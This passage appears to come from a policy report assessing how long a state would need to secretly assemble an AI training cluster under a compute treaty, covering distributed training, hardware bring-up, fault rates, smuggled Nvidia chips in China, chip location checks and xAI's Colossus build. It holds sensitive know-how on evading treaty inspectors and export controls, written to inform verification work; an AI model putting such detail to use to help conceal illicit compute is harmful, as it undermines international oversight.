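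Google DeepMind found almost no loss of quality in its tests. Its models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent after ordinary training, and results matched for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also finds that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. That is a reason to expect smaller losses at frontier scale, but the largest finished run over the internet, Covenant-72B, took only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. That is about half the MIRI draft's limit and a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges it somewhat old-fashioned for 2026.

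Larger demonstrations are less complete. The company 0G advertises a test with a 107-billion-parameter model. The test showed that 0G's software could handle a model of that size, but it did not produce a finished model for others to use.

### What this means for assembly time and for inspectors

Using several sites could shorten assembly because a violator would no longer need one very large power supply. A state with several medium-sized data centers might save months, but training would be somewhat less efficient and the software more complicated.

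A violator could also begin training at the first site while technicians were still working on the others. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, extra groups of chips joined a run for part of its duration. Raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 during those periods cut the run to 62 percent of its original time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training with the same temporary additions. The method also tolerates a mixture of chip generations, which a hidden stock would probably contain.

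*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because several smaller sites might be able to work as one. If they can, the absence of any large unexplained building is much weaker evidence that no hidden cluster exists.

Rahman concludes that distributed training could let developers reach frontier scale without a large data center, so rules on computing need ways to detect scattered projects. Rahman works at MIRI, which added the memory limit to its draft treaty in response to this research. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a frontier-scale project using unregistered sites and multiplies the number of sites by five. Such a project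 would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might report the project, and an inspection of one site might lead to the rest.

MIRI's calculation applies to sites small enough to be legal. A government willing to break the registration rule as well could use a few larger sites, which would need fewer people and cost much less. Any such site would be a clear violation if inspectors found it, and Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips or more to be fairly easy to find.

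## From first power-on to a stable training run

A hidden cluster with power, cooling and a finished network still isn't ready to train. Some machines won't start, and some cables will be loose or in the wrong port. Engineers test single servers first and the whole cluster last, because a fault is much easier to find in one server than among a thousand.

*From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) is the fullest public account of this work. It describes how the small AI company Imbue and its suppliers set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers. Hardware and diagnostic tools have improved since then, but the order of the work is much the same.

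### The stages of bring-up

Power and coolant come first, along with leak checks for liquid-cooled racks. Imbue's fan-cooled servers didn't need those checks, but about 10 percent of them failed to start, mostly because of physical defects such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and accelerators that the system didn't detect. At that rate, about 1,250 of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fail to start at first power-on.

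Engineers then install an operating system and drivers and make the firmware versions match. Firmware updates fixed several of Imbue's early problems, including false temperature readings that made fans run at full speed. But they were also one of the two usual causes of large network failures, especially when only half the cluster had received them.

The next test is a small training job on each server alone. Many of Imbue's servers failed it. Technicians had to slide 200-pound machines out of their racks, remove the accelerators and put them back in. In about a quarter of the servers, they also had to reseat fragile internal cables. If a quarter of the servers in a 12,500-server cluster needed the same repairs, and each took two technicians two hours, 100 technicians working ten hours a day would need about 12 days.

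Imbue's network had 320 switches, and at first its management software couldn't detect any of them. The wiring plan was wrong, so the top layer formed eight separate networks instead of one. After technicians rewired it, almost every port overheated because gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front. Many links then failed only when they carried traffic. To find them, Imbue sent as much data as possible through every port at once. Some switches crashed temporarily, and engineers disabled or repaired every port that failed.

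Burn-in means running the equipment hard for long enough for weak parts to fail before training begins. Imbue's test of communication between servers could take 12 to 24 hours to expose a fault, and the stress test for a Vera Rubin rack takes 147 hours. Even a long burn-in can miss faults. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper cabling at the back of GB200 racks was still unreliable after burn-in, and that no developer had yet completed a large training run on these racks.

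Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of training on about 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts at tasks. Reflection ran it asynchronously, so the chips didn't all have to wait for each other at every step. This makes it weaker evidence about runs in which they do.

Some problems appear only in a trial run at full size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, 480 of which trained a single model. Tests on two to four servers had gone well, but with 60 servers the run took more than eight hours to start, because the servers overwhelmed the storage system with small, scattered requests. Five organizations compared their data to find the cause and cut the startup time to less than eight minutes. Some of Imbue's servers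 had power supplies that faltered only when every component was working at its limit, which usually happened only in real training.

The last stage is tuning the training software. On the Korean cluster, throughput fell by 22 percent when the run grew from 16 servers to 60, until engineers changed how they divided the model. Patel and Nishball report that utilization in a test on 128 H100s rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 through better software alone. A violator could use today's software on old H100s and continue tuning during the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 percent of recorded training incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Poor tuning therefore lengthens the training run more than it delays the start.

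### Why faults matter more in a larger cluster

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78 percent of them. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this count into one fault per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run almost six years between faults, but a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 30 minutes. Network links alone could cause faults that often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour if each link between a chip and its switch lasted five years on average.

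After a fault, engineers restart the run from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Frequent saves take time away from training, while rare saves mean repeating more work after each fault. Let δ be the time one save takes, M the average time between faults and T the time between saves. Since a fault comes on average halfway between two saves, the share of time lost is

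δ/T + T/(2M).

The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM), where it equals √(2δ/M). Epoch AI estimates that Meta's saves took about 2.5 seconds. With 16,384 chips, M is about 11,000 seconds, so the best interval is √(2 × 2.5 × 11,000), or roughly 235 seconds, and the loss is 2.1 percent. With 100,000 chips, M falls to 1,800 seconds and the best interval to 95 seconds, while the loss rises to 5.3 percent.

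Each restart also takes time. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's rough estimate of five minutes per restart for Meta's run.

| Chips in one run | Time between faults | Best interval between saves | Lost to saves and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 16 minutes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 5 minutes | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 4 minutes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
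| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.3% | 17% |
| 500,000 | 6 minutes | 42 seconds | 12% | 83% |

Slower saves also waste time. If each save took 30 seconds, a cluster would lose 7 percent of its time to saves and repeated work with 16,384 chips, and 18 percent with 100,000. Restarts become the larger problem as the cluster grows, and with 500,000 H100s they would leave almost no time for training. A cluster of GB300 racks needs only about 200,000 chips for the same capacity. At the same fault rate per chip, it would have a fault every 15 minutes and lose a third of its time to restarts.

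Meta has since measured restarts on a cluster of nearly 100,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a restart took up to 10 minutes even after much work to shorten it. They expect a fault every 18 minutes at this size, so restarts would leave only 44 percent of the time for training. Their earlier job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. At that lower rate, the larger cluster would have a fault every 50 minutes rather than every 18, so faults per chip may also increase with cluster size.

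Salpekar and colleagues reduce the loss by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue training. This cuts the delay for the whole cluster to about three minutes and raises useful time to 80 percent. A run that needs 90 days of uninterrupted training would take about 113 days instead of 205. The job on 32,000 chips reached 95 to 97 percent without this method, so a violator would need it only for a much larger cluster.

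### Stored, mixed and second-hand chips

Meta's rate comes from a cluster that was past its early failures. Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually has more faults during a break-in period because of manufacturing and installation defects. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), training on a brand-new cluster made faulty accelerators more likely and required extra maintenance and tests. Stored chips that nobody had switched on would still have to go through this period.

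Second-hand chips have usually survived their break-in, but they may be worn or have faults their previous owner never noticed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that training can activate hidden defects in marginal hardware that would probably pass a factory stress test. A chip that worked well for years on lighter tasks might therefore fail in a training run.

Unfamiliar hardware can be far less reliable than Meta's H100s. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. At first, half of the jobs on more than 1,440 chips failed within 2.67 hours, which implies roughly ten times as many faults per chip as in Llama 3's training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every half hour. Many jobs failed in the first 5 to 20 minutes, before training had begun, so Microsoft began testing every server before assigning it a job.

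Microsoft also found that different accelerators and their software could give different results for the same calculation. Engineers spent 4 days tracing one numerical bug. They spent 11 days on one unstable run and 14 on another, both of which turned out to have poorly chosen training settings. A violator that mixed several kinds of chips in one run would first have to check whether their results differed. It could avoid much of this work by giving each kind of chip its own group or site.

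### Spare servers and skilled workers

The number of spare servers a cluster needs depends on how quickly its owner can repair or replace broken ones. Epoch AI calculates that a million-chip cluster would lose 20 servers an hour. If each replacement took a day, 480 spares, less than half a percent of the cluster, would be enough. Small clusters have proportionally more spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four spare servers for 60 in use, and Imbue recommends having 10 to 20 percent more machines than a run requires. The Korean cluster had three spares for 60 servers, and small jobs often occupied them, which could delay a restart of the main run.

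A hidden project might have to do without the manufacturer's help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that only the vendor could make many of the repairs. At that rate, 6 to 15 percent of the servers might fail over a three-month run, or 750 to 1,900 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Repair shops in China could probably fix some of them. If a violator followed Imbue's advice, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would support a cluster of roughly 420,000 to 450,000.

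Imbue expects about 3 percent of machines with the newest hardware to break each week, but the same few machines cause much of the trouble. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main run. A violator with spare chips could therefore leave out the worst machines once it had identified them.

The hardest faults to trace are silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting a problem. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. This work requires people who understand both the hardware and the training software.

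A project needs only a small number of these specialists. Imbue did much of the work with a small team, but it had help from Dell, Nvidia and the owners of the data center. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during 54 days of the Llama 3 run, because automated systems handled the other faults. A secret project would have to build such systems or copy them, and Imbue and Microsoft have published much of their code. China also has experienced engineers. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators productive for up to 97 percent of the time.

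### Whether AI agents shorten the work

Microsoft's cluster provides the most detailed evidence. When the cause of a fault is unknown, an AI agent compares measurements from different servers, then proposes and checks explanations until it has identified one faulty machine. Another agent writes rules so the system can recognize the same fault next time. Between March and July 2025, the average time to resume a job fell from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes, and the share of accelerator time in productive use rose from 12 to 94 percent.

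Most of that gain probably didn't come from AI. Productive use had already reached 85 percent in April, when Microsoft introduced automatic detection based on fixed rules, and the paper doesn't measure the agents' contribution separately. Language models did help engineers find two causes of slow training they hadn't known about. One was Python's automatic memory cleanup, which ran at different times on different chips and made the others wait. Imbue's engineers had found the same problem with profiling tools.

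Late-2026 models are much better at software work than those Microsoft used, so agents probably save more time now, especially for an inexperienced team. A secret project could run a downloadable model on its own chips instead of sending its logs to an outside company. But many of Imbue's delays came from cables, overheating switches and defective parts, which a technician has to fix, though an agent may help diagnose them. Agents also can't shorten a 147-hour stress test, although a violator could skip it to save time and accept more faults later.

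### Bring-up time for the four cluster sizes

These rough estimates cover the time from first power-on to steady training on most of the cluster. The faster case assumes a week of stress tests, a day or more of tests between servers, and repair time that grows with the size of the cluster. The slower case is based mainly on Microsoft's experience with about 2,000 unfamiliar accelerators, which took a month to become useful and another three months to become reliable.

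| H100-equivalents | Experienced team, familiar hardware | New team, mixed or unfamiliar hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 2–4 weeks | 1–3 months |
| 100,000 | 1–2 months | 3–6 months |
| 500,000 | 2–3 months | 6 months or more |

Much of this time can overlap with installation, because engineers can test the first racks while technicians connect the others. Imbue ran training jobs on 100 to 200 servers while its network still had hundreds of faulty links.

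## What smuggled Nvidia chips in China show about working without the maker's support

The slower bring-up times apply to a team that gets little help from its hardware's maker. Many Chinese owners of Nvidia chips are already in this position. The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers, and a gray market of traders and repair shops now handles them. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China. This market is the nearest thing to a real test of whether a violator could run chips without a warranty, official spare parts or visits from the maker's engineers.

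### What Nvidia says and what it can withhold

Nvidia has long said that nobody can run a serious data center on smuggled chips. In July 2025 it called building one from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically," according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that such projects were a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair the systems. Nvidia also plays down the scale of smuggling, using the phrase "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

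Both claims serve Nvidia's interests, since they reassure American officials and discourage customers from buying diverted hardware. The claim about scale is roughly fair from Nvidia's perspective, because Epoch AI's median estimate puts the smuggled stock at about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But the same estimate amounts to about a third of China's capacity.

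Of the support Nvidia can withhold, replacement parts matter most. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips during a three-year warranty, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China.

Firmware and software updates matter most in a product's first year or two, while the maker is still fixing faults like those in the early GB200 racks. A chip that ran well on last year's versions will keep running well on them, though its owner misses later speed improvements. Without Nvidia's diagnostic tools and engineers, an owner may know that a server keeps failing but not which component to replace.

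Nvidia also can't enforce a cutoff alone, because it sells mainly through companies that build its chips into servers. It says that in June 2025 it stopped all sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation. Yet Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, enough for more than 240 racks, according to Malaysian trade records cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Commerce Department has also allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

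American policy has also been lenient toward chips already in use elsewhere. Guidance issued in May 2026 let firms that had bought controlled chips without a license keep operating them until further notice, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The gray market therefore doesn't show how well owners would manage if every government and supplier tried to cut them off.

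### Repair shops for H100s and A100s

By mid-2025, about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. BNN Bloomberg describes one in Shenzhen whose owners had fixed Nvidia's gaming processors for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. It repaired up to 500 a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each. It had a test room with space for 256 servers, set up like its customers' data centers. A second firm could repair up to 200 chips a month and charged about a tenth of each chip's original price. The work ranged from replacing fans to diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory.

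The companies reported these numbers themselves, and the numbers measure how many chips go through the workshops, not how well the chips work afterwards. But customers were paying for repairs, which suggests the hardware can be kept in service without Nvidia's support. The 256-server test room also has space for about 2,000 chips, far more than a shop would need to check one server at a time.

Industry sources told Reuters that some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. They said an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. If failures are spread evenly over time, 1.7 to 4.2 percent of chips need repair each month. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month. That is far more than the two Shenzhen firms could handle together, though a dozen firms of similar size might keep up.

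Over a 90-day training run, however, the same rate adds up to only 5 to 12.5 percent of the chips. A violator that kept 10 to 20 percent spare machines, as Imbue recommends, could finish the run without repairing any chips, provided its technicians could replace dead chips with good ones from the spares. A state that needs its chips for only a few months therefore depends much less on repair shops than one that must keep them in service for years.

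All this evidence is about older chips, which come in air-cooled servers of a common design. In July 2025, buyers in China were only beginning to switch to the newer B200.

### Servers with eight chips

The Financial Times found in July 2025 that Chinese distributors had been selling B200s to data center suppliers since May, and estimated total sales of restricted Nvidia chips at more than $1 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). A copy of the newspaper's report, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, describes the product as a ready-built "rack" of eight B200s with the software and other components needed to plug straight into a data center. Each "rack" weighed about 150 kilograms with packaging, so it was a single server rather than a rack-scale system. The contracts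 show that sellers offered working machines, but not what happened after delivery.

More direct evidence of smuggled chips in operation came in October 2026, when the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, adds that Lava used data from DCGM Exporter, Nvidia's own tool for reporting the condition of its chips. The tool takes readings from live machines, so the chips must have had power and working Nvidia software. Thirty-two chips would fill four ordinary servers. Lava couldn't establish where they were, and the readings don't show what they were computing or how long they had been running.

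Public institutions also buy restricted chips in small lots. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. They averaged about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one server. C4ADS considers its totals far too low because it counted only chips named in the documents it found.

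The prices buyers in China pay for smuggled servers with no warranty suggest that they expect the machines to work for more than a few months. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and took weeks to arrive, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). The Next Web reported that by June 2026, after arrests in the United States and Taiwan, a B300 server cost about $1 million in China, nearly twice the American list price.

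Nvidia's claim therefore looks wrong for single servers. Chinese owners can get them running, have them repaired and buy replacements, though at higher prices than elsewhere.

### One rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that one of Nvidia's rack-scale systems, which Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had once claimed were too big to smuggle, had reached Shanghai. Its account, carried in The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), relies on loan documents that companies had filed with Chinese regulators. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing placed the rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Bloomberg has said it has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment there.

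Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). Three days later Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample, with an export license. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that Gigabyte hasn't published the license and that nobody has explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

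At the import value of Megaspeed's chips, a rack of 72 would cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan, so either the price in China was far higher or Shuoyao pledged other equipment too. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

The filings show that the companies installed this equipment, but not that the rack ever ran a training job. Nor do they show whether anyone had trouble with its coolant or cable cartridges, the parts where the maker's help would matter most. A repair shop that can fix an H100 board doesn't necessarily have the equipment to test a whole liquid-cooled rack, and no public account describes a repair shop testing one. The gray market has shown that racks can be moved secretly, but it has produced almost no evidence on how well they run without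 support.

The lack of evidence may have more to do with transport than with reliability. Tom's Hardware relays a report that smugglers and their customers prefer eight-chip servers to the GB200 NVL72 because the servers are smaller. Nvidia says it has seen nothing to support the wider smuggling scheme described in that report. A state that stored NVL72 racks inside its own borders wouldn't have to get them through customs, so it would have less reason to avoid them.

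### Evidence of larger clusters

Reuters found the best public evidence of larger installations in a credit registry run by China's central bank. Companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of network equipment, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Much of the equipment was at the same Shanghai data center. The records don't identify the chips as banned models or show when they entered China.

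One entry describes 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a total speed of "989 PFLOPs," or 989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about 966 trillion per chip, close to the H100's 989 trillion. But the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023, does 16-bit arithmetic just as fast, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone smuggled these chips.

Another inventory lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards at the site. That is enough to give every chip in the second of the four reference clusters one port. Somebody was clearly equipping the data center for large jobs. However, the main borrower rents servers to customers, and the cards may have connected several separate clusters or been kept as spares.

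Chinese military purchases fall short of this scale. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. H100s appear in 58 of them and A100s in 177. The largest contract, from the National University of Defense Technology, was for a 474-server cluster at about $55 million, or $116,000 per server. That is roughly a quarter of the highest price in the Shanghai records, so the servers probably didn't have eight H100s each. The records also contain failed tenders and complaints of scarce supply, which suggests that even the military has had some trouble getting what it wanted.

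The quantities in American prosecutions are much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China. He pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the company is not under investigation. Epoch AI estimates that this sum represents about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025. A plea deal in a smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Taiwan has charged nine people over exports of B300s, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

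In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reported that Alice Huang's network helped ship at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* puts the number moved into China at 240,000. But the network also sold access to computing power, and a Korean broadcast on the same reporting did not establish how much hardware physically entered the country, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026). These figures measure total supply to many customers, and the smuggling cases provide little evidence of how many chips any one customer connected.

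Finished models might settle the question if anyone could show where their developers trained them. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) repeats an allegation that DeepSeek trained models at a site in Inner Mongolia on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* says the Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 with potentially smuggled Blackwells. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

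Such signs don't show whether a Chinese company is using smuggled chips or renting chips abroad, which American rules have generally permitted. Moonshot relies on foreign data centers enough that it expects losing them to stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times. No public source documents a frontier model trained inside China on a large cluster of smuggled chips. The supply of chips makes such a cluster plausible, and DeepSeek's work on legally bought H800s suggests that China has engineers who could build it.

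### How long the chips were there before anyone found out

Most of the dates are approximate. Loan and lease records show when a company listed its equipment, which may be long after the equipment arrived.

| Hardware | Presence in China | Evidence that it ran | Public exposure | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 servers on the gray market | On sale from May 2025 | None, but sold ready to use | July 2025 | About 2 months |
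| Servers in the Supermicro case | April–May 2025 | None | March 2026 | 10–11 months |
| 56 chips for universities and institutes | Bought July 2025–January 2026 | None | September 2026 | 8–14 months |
| B300s on China Telecom's network | Arrival unknown | Live readings | October 2026 | Unknown |
| GB200 server and 32 H200 servers in Shanghai | By late 2025 | Listed at a data center | November 2026 | About a year or more |
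| GB300 rack in Shanghai | Arrived between late 2025 and November 2026 | Installed, workload unknown | November 2026 | About a year at most |
| 512 leased servers, mostly in Shanghai, chip type unproven | Leased May–December 2024 | Financed for a rental business | November 2026 | 2–2½ years |

In most of these cases, the hardware could have completed a 90-day training run before the public heard of it. The delays are only a rough guide to detection under a treaty, partly because governments often know more than they publish. For example, the Commerce Department had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the charges became public. But the table also leaves out undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have uncovered between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a median of 25 percent.

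The Shanghai equipment became known because companies borrowed money against it and Chinese lenders recorded the collateral. A government that already owned its chips would not need such a loan. Commercial secrecy is also weaker than state secrecy, because traders have to advertise and repair shops post videos of their test rooms on social media.

### What location checks could change

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, propose software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. The US government could make regular proof a condition of importing chips. The check can time the chip's reply to a trusted server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometers from the server.

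Nvidia was introducing technology of this kind for its own products, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*, and HardverFokusz.hu described a new tracking tool as still in development in October 2026. Nvidia denies putting secret trackers in its products. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, that denial followed a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments.

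Regular location checks would mainly help investigators detect chip smuggling sooner. Gigabyte's export records end in Malaysia, and the rack turned up in Shanghai about a year later. Weekly checks would have shown investigators within days that the rack had moved or stopped responding, and which exporter and customer to question. Instead, Nvidia relied on inspections and sales records, and according to Stanciuc, it undercounted the chips that Megaspeed bought through other companies by 50,000.

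The benefit is smaller for a hidden national stock. An unpowered chip in a warehouse can't respond to a check, and its failure to respond would raise an alarm only if the chip were on a register. Many chips in a stock hidden today would also predate the feature. Checking which country a chip is in would not help if the chip is legal there. Inspectors would need to know whether it was in a declared building, which requires a much more precise location than "not in China."

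Location checks also don't stop a chip from working. They are useful because a state would have to either declare a chip or explain why it had stopped reporting its location. A missing report would start detection before any chips left the warehouse.

### Why a state might find it easier, or harder

Smugglers have much smaller budgets than governments, and their customers take whatever models are for sale. A state preparing for a violation could buy one type of server in bulk, with matching spares, and pay repair firms to work only on those servers. At the prices Reuters reported, repairing 4,200 H100s a month would cost $6 million to $12 million, which is trivial compared with chips worth about $3 billion.

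A state that hides legally bought chips also has Nvidia's support until the agreement starts. The state's technicians can take Nvidia's training, install current firmware and learn which parts fail. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that ByteDance and Tencent have begun to receive H200s under American licenses, which reportedly cover about 75,000 chips for ten Chinese companies. That is close to the third reference size, although the chips have several owners and most of the chips have to stay in Hong Kong. Legal purchases also leave records of who received each chip, which make the chips easier to support but harder to hide.

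A state hiding its chips from a treaty would lose some of the gray market's advantages. Today the owner of a broken H100 can look for a repair shop online, because nobody in China is breaking a law. Under a treaty, every outside repairer would be a potential witness, so the state would have to do repairs within the project. If the treaty shut down the trade, the state could also no longer buy a replacement server within weeks. A violator racing against detection would need repairs done quickly, whereas commercial owners can leave a faulty machine switched off until someone has time for it.

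Inspectors therefore have little reason to add time for missing Nvidia support when they estimate how long a violator would need to build a cluster from air-cooled H100 servers. They have more reason to add time for liquid-cooled racks, especially early GB200s, because a team that had never run one might spend weeks on faults that Nvidia's engineers would recognize at once. Nobody has yet shown how many weeks, and a state that had already operated a few declared racks would probably need fewer.

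## Total assembly time for clusters of four sizes

Several companies have built whole clusters openly, and the dates of those builds show how the separate tasks fit together. The fastest well-documented build is Colossus, which xAI built in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024.

### How long Colossus took

On September 2, 2024, Elon Musk announced in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish." Nvidia (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, repeated the figure in October and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors from later that year, also gives 122 days. A company can be held liable for false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a social media post. But none of the three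 sources specifies which event marked the start of the 122 days.

Counting back 122 days from September 1 gives May 2. That fits the timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, which puts the groundbreaking in May 2024 and the completion of 200,000 chips 276 days later, in February 2025.

| Day | Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 2, 2024 | Work starts |
| 30–59 | June 2024 | Mobile generators arrive |
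| 62 | July 3, 2024 | The first rack arrives (inferred) |
| 81 | July 22, 2024 | Training begins on part of the cluster |
| 122 | September 1, 2024 | xAI reports 100,000 chips online |
| 250 | January 7, 2025 | The main grid connection is still unfinished |
| 276 | February 2, 2025 | The cluster reaches 200,000 chips |

Nvidia doesn't give dates for the 19 days between the first rack's arrival and the start of training. Musk said the system went live on July 22, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live*. If training began that day, the first rack arrived around July 3. Only about a third of the chips, 32,000, were online at launch, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. On these dates, xAI spent 62 days preparing the building, 19 getting the first third of the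 chips to train, and 41 adding the rest, so installing the whole cluster took about 60 days. Some news stories mistakenly gave the 19 days as the time for the entire project. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* corrects this mistake in its text, despite its headline.

The 122 days also exclude the time needed to build a permanent power supply. In July the grid could provide only 8 megawatts, enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s. Mobile generators arrived in June, according to Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy and data center projects. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that the local utility was still arranging a new substation for the first 150 megawatts xAI had requested, and that the site was not fully online. Waiting for the grid would have more than doubled the build time.

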